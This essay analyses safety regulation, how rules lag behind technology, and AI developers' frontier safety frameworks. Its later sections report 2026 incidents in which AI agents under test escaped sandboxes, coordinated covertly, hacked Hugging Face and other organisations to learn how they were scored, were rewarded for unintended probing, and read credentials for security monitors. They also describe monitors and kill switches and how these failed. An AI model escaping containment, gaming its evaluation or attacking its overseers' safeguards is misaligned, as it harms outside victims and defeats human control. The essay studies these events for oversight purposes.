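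Tainter's curve also depends on people adding more of the same sort of thing. Gujarat's regulator got much more honest audits mainly by changing who chose and paid the auditors. In the United States, one press release about a fined employer improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. Both measures came decades after the original rules and were far better value than another layer of checks would have been. A regime with falling returns may therefore need a different kind of control, which cutting existing controls won't provide.

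He is probably right that simplifying is hard. To address the problem of too many regulators, Fingleton proposes merging two of them, but also creating a new Commission for Nuclear Regulation to make the final decisions.

### Deaths from closing reactors

Precautions can also shift risk to other people. After Fukushima, Japan gradually shut all its reactors and kept them shut while the government wrote new safety rules and operators tried to meet them. Utilities burned imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose most in the regions that had depended most on nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these differences to study deaths in 21 cities. They found that people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014. The cities held 28 percent of Japan's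 population, so the national total could be about 4,500 if the effect was the same elsewhere. That would be more than the roughly 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture that the authorities attribute to hardships after the disaster.

Germany closed ten of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha modelled how the country's power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imports had mostly filled the gap. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The version they published in 2022 put the total social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from those deaths.

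The closures removed some danger. If each of the ten reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, and a meltdown cost $200 billion, roughly the official estimate for Fukushima, the expected loss would be $200 million a year. Even if meltdowns were ten times as likely, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year, still less than the lower estimate of what the closures cost.

Both studies depend on a model of what would have happened otherwise, and closing a reactor is much more drastic than inspecting it. They are still good evidence that a safety decision can cause deaths that the safety regulator never counts. Coal smoke and cold homes were outside the nuclear regulators' remit, just as the carbon emissions Fingleton discusses are outside ONR's.

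### What a disaster costs

Too little safety can cost far more than safety management. BP estimated that the Deepwater Horizon spill cost it about $65 billion, after it fell behind schedule with a rig that cost around $1 million a day to run. The two 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion in direct costs.

These firms at least paid much of the cost themselves. American nuclear accident insurance covers only about $16 billion per accident, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of Fukushima. An owner that compares the price of a safety measure with its own possible losses will therefore buy less protection than the country needs, unless a regulator requires more.

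A regulator can use the same figures to test a proposed saving. The NRC expects its limits on the reactor safeguards committee to save about $390,000 a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). If that estimate is complete, the reviews the NRC is dropping would only need to lower the yearly chance of a $200 billion accident somewhere in America by 2 in a million to pay for themselves. Nobody can measure whether they lower it by that much. But builders lose far more money to idle crews and rework, so these reviews are an odd thing to cut to save money.

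The case for spending is strongest for catastrophic technologies. Suppose a pathogen has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year, a thousand times the figure in the table. At the same prices, the third barrier costs about £11,000 per death averted, and the fifth costs only £1.1 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would then justify five barriers instead of two, provided that engineers could find five that don't all fail for the same reason.

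## How fast rules follow technology

Even a barrier that is well worth its price prevents nothing until somebody installs it, and the dilemma that Edward Parson took from David Collingridge suggests that this will usually be too late. Collingridge wrote in 1980, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes his main example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the problems, people had built too much around the car for change to be easy.

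Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many researchers cite the dilemma without engaging much with them. He wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep several options open. Many small power stations, for example, leave more room to change course than a few huge ones. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much of it to buy without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, a kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Croy's own view, that knowledge comes by degrees, is more useful. In 1990 people could foresee far more about the effects of electric cars than anyone in 1908 could about the first cars.

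In his 1997 paper on drift, Jens Rasmussen wrote that technology was changing much faster than management, and that legislation lagged even further behind. He thought detailed rules from above could work in a stable society, where an expert could analyse a job once and write instructions that stayed correct. In *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) concluded that industry could no longer manage risk by responding to past accidents, and should instead keep measuring the safety of its operations against a stated target.

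Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the difference in speed between technology and regulation the "pacing problem" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) presents evidence that technologies such as computing and DNA sequencing have improved exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down. For example, an American air pollution law directed the EPA to update its ozone standard periodically, but Congress tied the law's requirements to one particular standard, so enforcing them after an update would have been absurd.

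The dates of rules are better evidence of how late regulation is than exponential growth in computing power, which doesn't measure how much new danger regulators face.

### Four lags

The comparison is rough because the cases in the table are not a random sample and the time in each is measured from a different kind of event.

| Rule | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore safety cases | Piper Alpha explosion, July 1988 | In force, May 1993 | 4.9 years |
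| | | End of transition, November 1995 | 7.4 years |
| American workplace standards, 1981–2010 | OSHA starts work | Final standard | Over 7 years on average |
| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6.6 and 7.3 years |
| American train control | Official recommendation, 1970 | Full operation, December 2020 | 50 years |

The workplace figure comes from a 2012 study by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that OSHA took between 15 months and 19 years to set a standard.

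The AI Act's high-risk duties cover uses such as screening job applicants. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even with the postponement, the AI Act will have taken about as long as an average American workplace standard. But ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the European Commission proposed the Act, and legislators had to add duties for general-purpose models during negotiations. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk duties from the original proposal are due to apply.

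American railways took far longer to install equipment that stops a train automatically when its driver misses a red signal. In 1969 two passenger trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people, according to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019). The NTSB recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration consider automatic train control where passenger trains had to pass each other. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. finally has a system to prevent deadly rail accidents* (2021) reports that the industry was close to collapse in the 1970s and could not have paid for such a system. It also reports that in the 1990s the railway regulator estimated that automatic control would prevent about seven deaths a year, and decided it could not order the equipment because the benefits did not cover the cost.

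In September 2008 a commuter train driver who was texting passed a red signal in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks Congress made train control compulsory. The detailed regulations took another four years, including a court case. Most railways were going to miss the 2015 deadline, so Congress gave them five more years. In December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was working on all 57,536 miles of track where it was required.

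The idea was much older than the NTSB's recommendation. In June 1906 Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated the railways, to investigate the need for automatic control of trains. A federal board later reported that railways must develop automatic stops as quickly as possible, according to a newspaper report, *Compulsory Adoption of Block Signal System Is Recommended*. In 1922 the commission ordered 49 railways to install them. It added 45 more in 1924, according to a trade-journal report, *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads*. These orders covered only one or two sections of each railway. Full coverage came in 2020, 114 years after Congress called for the investigation.

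Slow procedure explains only part of the delay. An NTSB board member quoted by Trains (2021) said that train control could have prevented 154 accidents since 1969, which killed 305 people, or about six a year. The industry puts the system's cost at $14 billion. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the government's figure, the prevented deaths would take more than 200 years to cover that cost, not counting injuries, damage and any gains in efficiency. Government economists also warned in the 1990s that higher fares could push rail passengers into cars, where more of them would die.

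Train control therefore fits the theories badly. Officials knew about the danger from the beginning, and trains were not changing especially fast. For most of the 50 years, the people who could have required the system didn't think it was worth the money, and faster rulemaking would not have changed their minds. The 12 years after Congress required it are a better measure of how long the work took. One freight company had to build about 6,000 radio towers and fit computers to 5,000 locomotives.

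### When a late rule can catch up

A late rule can still reduce harm if the technology is spreading slowly. Suppose that N units of it are in use, such as flights or cars, and each has a risk p of killing somebody. Then

expected deaths = N × p

If N grows by a fraction g each year while p falls by a fraction r, expected deaths are multiplied each year by (1 + g) × (1 − r). They fall only if r is greater than g ÷ (1 + g). To hold expected deaths steady, p has to fall by just under 5 percent a year if N grows by 5 percent a year, and by half each year if N doubles every year.

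Airlines have met this condition over the long run. They carry about eight times as many passengers as in the late 1970s, but the risk of death per boarding fell to about one-eighteenth between 1978–1987 and 2018–2022, so expected deaths fell by more than half. Judging by some of the figures, the risk may have stopped falling since 2019. If so, airlines no longer meet the condition, and deaths would double about every 16 years at the same average growth in traffic.

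Regulators caught up with car exhaust in the same way. Americans drive about three times as many miles as in 1970, but the EPA says new cars emit roughly 99 percent less of the common pollutants. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a race between growing human activity and innovations that make each unit of it cleaner, and judges it nearly a dead heat, perhaps with the environment slightly ahead. Parson explains that opponents of regulation often win at first, but as the pollution grows and engineers improve the controls, they find it harder to argue that the problem is too small or the remedy impossible.

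The size of the task depends on how much the technology spreads before the rule arrives. If N doubles every T years and a rule takes L years, N grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) in the meantime. To bring expected deaths back to where they started, the rule must cut p by

1 − 2^(−L/T)

For airlines, N doubles about every 16 years, so a rule that takes five years has to cut the risk by about a fifth to offset that growth. If N doubled every year, the same rule would have to cut the risk by 97 percent.

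This calculation assumes that p stays constant until the rule arrives. That is reasonable for an airliner whose design hardly changes, but less so for AI, because a new model may be able to do harmful things that last year's model couldn't. A rule made after the first accident also comes too late if that accident is a pandemic.

### AI in doublings

The best-known measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the company's own Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, which is nearly eight doublings in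 35 months. Anthropic estimated in the same article that task length was doubling roughly every four months. Britain's AI Security Institute found nearly the same rate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using a stricter measure that requires models to succeed 80 percent of the time.

Britain's offshore regulations came into force 59 months after Piper Alpha. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double about 15 times in that period, a roughly 30,000-fold increase. It would double another seven times before the regulations' transition period ended.

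This is a way to express the lag, not a forecast. METR's highest reading so far is at least 16 hours, and 15 more doublings would mean tasks that take a person about 260 working years. METR already considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's older estimate of about seven months, for 2019 to 2025, gives a little over eight doublings in the same 59 months, or about a 350-fold increase.

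Task length doesn't measure risk either. A model that can do 12-hour software maintenance tasks isn't necessarily dangerous, and it fails at half of them. The harm a model can do also depends on which systems it can reach and what safeguards it has. Risk could grow much more slowly than task length if safeguards improve, or jump suddenly if a new model can complete a cyberattack that earlier models always failed partway through.

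But the number of doublings is a good guide to how outdated a rule's evidence may be. The AI Act's main high-risk duties now apply 16 months later than planned, long enough for about four more doublings. To control a problem within one doubling of noticing it, a regulator would have to act within four months, and every rule in the table took much longer.

### Rules that need less rewriting

A goal-setting rule can outlast the equipment it was written for. British inspectors still apply the 1949 ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test, including to machines developed since then. American reactor regulations, by contrast, were written around water-cooled designs, so the country needed a new licensing framework for other kinds, which took from 2019 to 2026.

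Even when rules set goals, somebody still has to keep up with the technology. Bennett Moses, a law professor in Sydney, argued in 2007 that laws that avoid naming particular technologies may deal properly with existing ones but don't work when technology keeps changing. She thinks the solution lies more in legal institutions than in drafting. According to a chapter in Marchant and colleagues on principles-based regulation, which is closely related to goal-setting, broad principles can leave firms unsure what the law requires and may gradually harden into detailed rules. The regulator also needs more information and cooperation from firms. This is a serious difficulty for AI, because developers know their models much better than any official does.

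### Deciding before the test

A company or regulator can save time by deciding in advance how it will respond to a test result. Many frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers say which dangerous capabilities they test for, work this way. The developer promises to have specified safeguards in place before going further with a model that shows a certain capability. The British rule similarly keeps a dangerous air tank out of use until it is repaired.

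The tests have to be frequent enough. If a capability doubles every four months and a developer tests for it every six, the capability can grow nearly threefold between tests, so the developer should set the trigger well below the level it considers dangerous.

A written trigger also works only if people are willing to obey it. NASA's engineers, for example, kept relaxing their limit on O-ring damage. Such a commitment is therefore more believable when someone outside the organization sees the results and can stop the work.

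### Inspectors with the power to act

The best evidence that a permanent regulator can act quickly comes from aviation. The FAA could ground Boeing's jets the day after the door panel blew out because it already had the legal power, the technical staff and a list of the aircraft.

But a permanent regulator can also hesitate, as the FAA did between the two 737 MAX crashes. Federal regulators oversaw the railways for the whole 50 years, but the Federal Railroad Administration had to show that the benefits of train control exceeded its costs, and it couldn't. The NTSB wanted the system throughout but had no authority to order it. Because the NTSB is separate from the regulators, its investigators are free to criticize them, but the regulators can also ignore its recommendations for decades.

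### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry date, or sunset clause, forces legislators to review a rule when they know more. According to Marchant and colleagues, legislators often renew such rules without seriously reconsidering them. Legislators can also fail to renew a rule that people still want. The American programme to protect chemical plants from terrorist attack expired in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it, and its inspectors lost their authority.

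A compulsory review avoids the second problem because the old rule stays in force. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, at first required countries only to halve their use of the main ones. It also required regular reviews of the science and let countries tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing the main chemicals by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. The original treaty, however, came 13 years after chemists identified the danger.

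American agencies can issue uncontroversial rules faster through direct final rulemaking, a procedure described by Marchant and colleagues. The agency publishes a rule that takes effect unless even one person submits an adverse comment, in which case the agency withdraws it. The procedure therefore works for correcting a badly worded paragraph, but not for a rule that would cost an industry billions.

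### Slowing the technology

The number of doublings during a lag is L ÷ T, so slowing the technology helps as much as speeding up the regulator. If AI task length doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would double about seven times in 59 months and grow by a factor of about 170 instead of 30,000. The FAA's limit on 737 MAX production slows the growth of N in the harm equation while Boeing improves its factories.

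A slowdown has to last to make much difference. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in 2026, as Axios reported that August. Even if the pause had stopped all progress in AI, it would have delayed it by only about a ninth of a doubling time. A company that stops for longer risks losing ground to its competitors, so a lasting slowdown probably requires governments or several developers to act together.

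Governments have sometimes written the rules before a technology entered commercial use. In 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened, American law began requiring private companies to get a licence for a reactor. The government could do this because it had controlled nuclear technology from the beginning. Licensing didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, but it stopped companies from building reactors first and arguing about regulation afterwards.

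Genetic engineering is the most encouraging case. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The NIH published safety rules 23 months later, in June 1976, before anyone was known to have been harmed. It relaxed the rules as scientists gained experience and the feared dangers didn't appear.

Parson recommends a similar approach for other powerful technologies. He wants regulators to act earlier and on weaker evidence, and sometimes to control the research itself, as long as they can tighten or loosen the controls as they learn. He admits that this would shift power from elected legislators to technical experts, and that companies would need a way to challenge the experts' decisions. Public funding also gave the NIH leverage over biologists that regulators lack over the leading AI developers, who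 raise most of their money from investors and customers.

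## How AI developers' risk management has performed

AI developers have written most of the safety rules they work under. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out their policies on dangerous capabilities. Twelve companies had published one by late 2025. Six others had made the same promise but not kept it, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

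These policies had few practical tests until 2026. Then models became capable enough to reach some of the limits the policies set, and several broke into outside organizations' computers during their developers' tests.

### What developers have in place

Developers look for hazards by testing each new model for a short list of dangers. Most of the twelve companies cover two to four, usually including help with cyberattacks, help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control over the model. Hardly any commit to looking for other dangers.

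For limits, developers use capability thresholds, such as the "High" and "Critical" levels set by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They promise particular safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that a threshold makes sense only if the company has first decided how much risk is acceptable, as aviation regulators have. When they wrote, no AI developer had done so explicitly. Their reasoning can be put as a sum:

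successful attacks per year = attempts × chance of success with the model's help × share of attempts that the safeguards miss

Without a stated risk tolerance, nobody outside an AI company can judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose 100 groups a year try to use a model to attack a power grid, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding with the model's full help. If society will tolerate one success every ten years, the safeguards must stop 90 percent of attempts. If the next model doubles the chance of success, the safeguards must stop 95 percent.

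The barriers include training that discourages harmful actions, filters that block dangerous requests, and sandboxes, which are closed computing environments where models run during tests. Developers also use other AI models to monitor a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes this combination as defence in depth.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models to show that its risk management is adequate. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses a model as an agent, which takes many steps on its own with software tools. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitting that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.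 Unlike the operator of a British oil platform, OpenAI doesn't need a regulator to accept its safety cases.

Outside inspection is at an early stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. It sorts possible audits into four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, at which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and the two highest are not yet feasible. Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI models and would gain from more auditing, but their description of current practice fits what happened later in 2026.

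Enforcement depends mainly on two laws. Developers covered by the European Union's AI Act can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fines also give companies a reason to be vague, because a framework that says only that the company "may consider" a pause is hard to violate.

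### Marks out of a hundred

Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion.

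| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the largest gap, which should be the easiest to close because doing so requires no new science. Any company can appoint a senior risk officer or ask internal auditors to check its safety work. Yet the median score for having such an officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The gap in analysis is harder to close, since even a company that copied everyone's best ideas would score only 39 percent.

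The scores cannot show how far AI is behind older industries, because the researchers didn't score an airline or a nuclear operator. They chose the criteria and weights themselves, and SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third. They also scored companies' promises, which can differ from what they do. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results it had promised.

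Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest scores, both had serious incidents in 2026. The incidents don't make their frameworks useless, since both companies also had some of the most capable models, and a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. But they are a reason not to treat a high score as evidence of safety, as BP did with its injury rate.

### Limits under pressure

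A limit is most useful when a developer has to give something up to obey it. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published that August, left them out. Stelling and colleagues don't establish that xAI dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but they found other companies that had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

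In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would temporarily pause training if "our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company's reasoning that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise the company that keeps them falls behind and less careful companies take the lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stricter ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry.

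The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The same post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding itself "to the mast". According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some now think that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything.

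The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it still holds when rivals are catching up. Anthropic did at least make its change publicly and give reasons, unlike NASA, which gradually came to accept damaged O-rings. The company added some outside checks in return. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewers. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July.

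On 7 August, OpenAI decided that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that meeting these controls caused significant costs and delays. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. It began releasing the model two days later, 27 days after it first suspected this. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

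The threshold led OpenAI to stop some of its work and restrict the product. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was also rewriting the document that contains the threshold. There are good reasons to update a policy that dates largely from 2023, but without a published list of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI is updating the policy or weakening it.

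### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and it relied on a sandbox to keep them off the internet. It mistakenly gave them some impossible tasks. Agents working on those tasks looked for ways to cheat, got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

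Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

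The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet from the sandbox, and around this time an internal team notices | Testing continues |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about the agents' network activity | On-call staff trace it to a test and decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of a shared server | OpenAI rebuilds the server and resumes testing on 7 July |
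| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI doesn't detect it |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face catches and contains the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigates and links them to Hugging Face on 20 July |
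| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |

Hugging Face noticed the breach of its systems before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI identified itself as the source. OpenAI made its public statement two days after its own alert, which is quick by the standards of most industries. The long delay came earlier, in the 46 days between the first escape in May and the breach.

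OpenAI used AI monitors to read its models' reasoning when employees used the models for programming, but it had mostly not extended this monitoring to research. It also had no specific procedure for a model that misbehaved in this way, so nobody had decided which signs staff must report to their superiors or who should stop a test. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and on-call staff had identified it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand what it meant.

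In its report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. Perrow explained Three Mile Island in a similar way, as an unforeseeable interaction of small failures. But OpenAI's three conditions had appeared together by mid-May, when agents with tasks they could not complete began leaving notes for one another, so the incident looks much more like a failure to get a known warning to the right people.

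Training had also made the problem worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly probed their surroundings when their normal tools failed. Some succeeded by methods OpenAI had not intended and then received rewards, which are scores that make a behaviour more likely in future.

Most of what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The three investigators spent six days at the company, took no payment and received more than a thousand transcripts. But their scope excluded the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report called these terms extremely restrictive and asked for the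 sort of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has.

METR, where two of the three investigators work, has since called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents. METR wants investigators to check whether training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

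### Breaches at other developers

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found similar breaches. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The earliest breach therefore went undisclosed for at least three months. The tests were misconfigured and lacked the boundary that should have kept the models away from real systems. One model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

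The news spread encouragingly fast. Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days after OpenAI's statement, whereas the engineer's warning about Davis-Besse never reached Three Mile Island. Less encouragingly, Anthropic seems to have checked for breaches only because another company had an accident.

OpenAI disclosed another six safety incidents on 16 September and introduced a new process for employees to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Two months later, California's attorney general sued the company. He claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and accuses it of ignoring signs of escape and obstructing his inquiries (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says that it has investigated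 openly and that every major developer faces the same problem.

If the figure of 80 is right, the public had heard about only a small part of the record. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports the state's claim that OpenAI privately notified dozens of organizations that its agents had got into their systems, and that most of these cases had received little publicity. The notices let those organizations protect themselves, but other developers could not learn from the cases the way airlines learn from pilots' reports to NASA.

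### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI's first response, in August, was to pause reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitors to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. The monitors add about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models they cover. OpenAI set a target of raising alerts within 30 minutes. If an alert concerned a serious breach, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was false.

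On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The new system's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by roughly two hours.

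OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system to deal with the part that had failed in September. Each research job now needs Control Room's permission every time it asks a model for output. Once staff or a monitor orders a job to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself breaks down, no job gets permission. This is good engineering because it doesn't depend on the research job responding to the order. But the 35 seconds start only after somebody decides to intervene, and that decision was the slow step in both June and September. CIOL's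 *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many alarms were false.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. This is stronger evidence than a new policy document because the model was nearly ready to sell.

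### Outsiders by invitation

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

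OpenAI named its first four evaluators in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests of its trained models.
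- Goodfire will study models while OpenAI is training them.

This is much deeper access than most evaluators have had, and it covers training, where the 2026 incidents began. But Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or its intellectual property. OpenAI also chose the evaluators, as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors before the trial there, so one who writes a harsh report might not be invited back.

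### How far the comparison with older industries goes

AI is harder to manage than a reactor or an airliner for several reasons, most obviously because its design keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. Air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews could perfect their routines because their equipment stayed much the same for decades, whereas AI developers have far less time before their systems change.

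Barriers also face a different kind of demand. Steam doesn't search a boiler for its weakest bolt, but agents under test searched OpenAI's systems for faults and shared what they found. Suppose a barrier stops 999 attempts out of 1,000. If 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

or about 70 percent. After that, the others can follow. Agents can attack the safeguards themselves as well. Among the 956 stored secrets that they read in OpenAI's own systems were credentials for its security monitoring tool. Multiplying the failure rates of separate barriers is therefore even less reliable here than it was at Fukushima.

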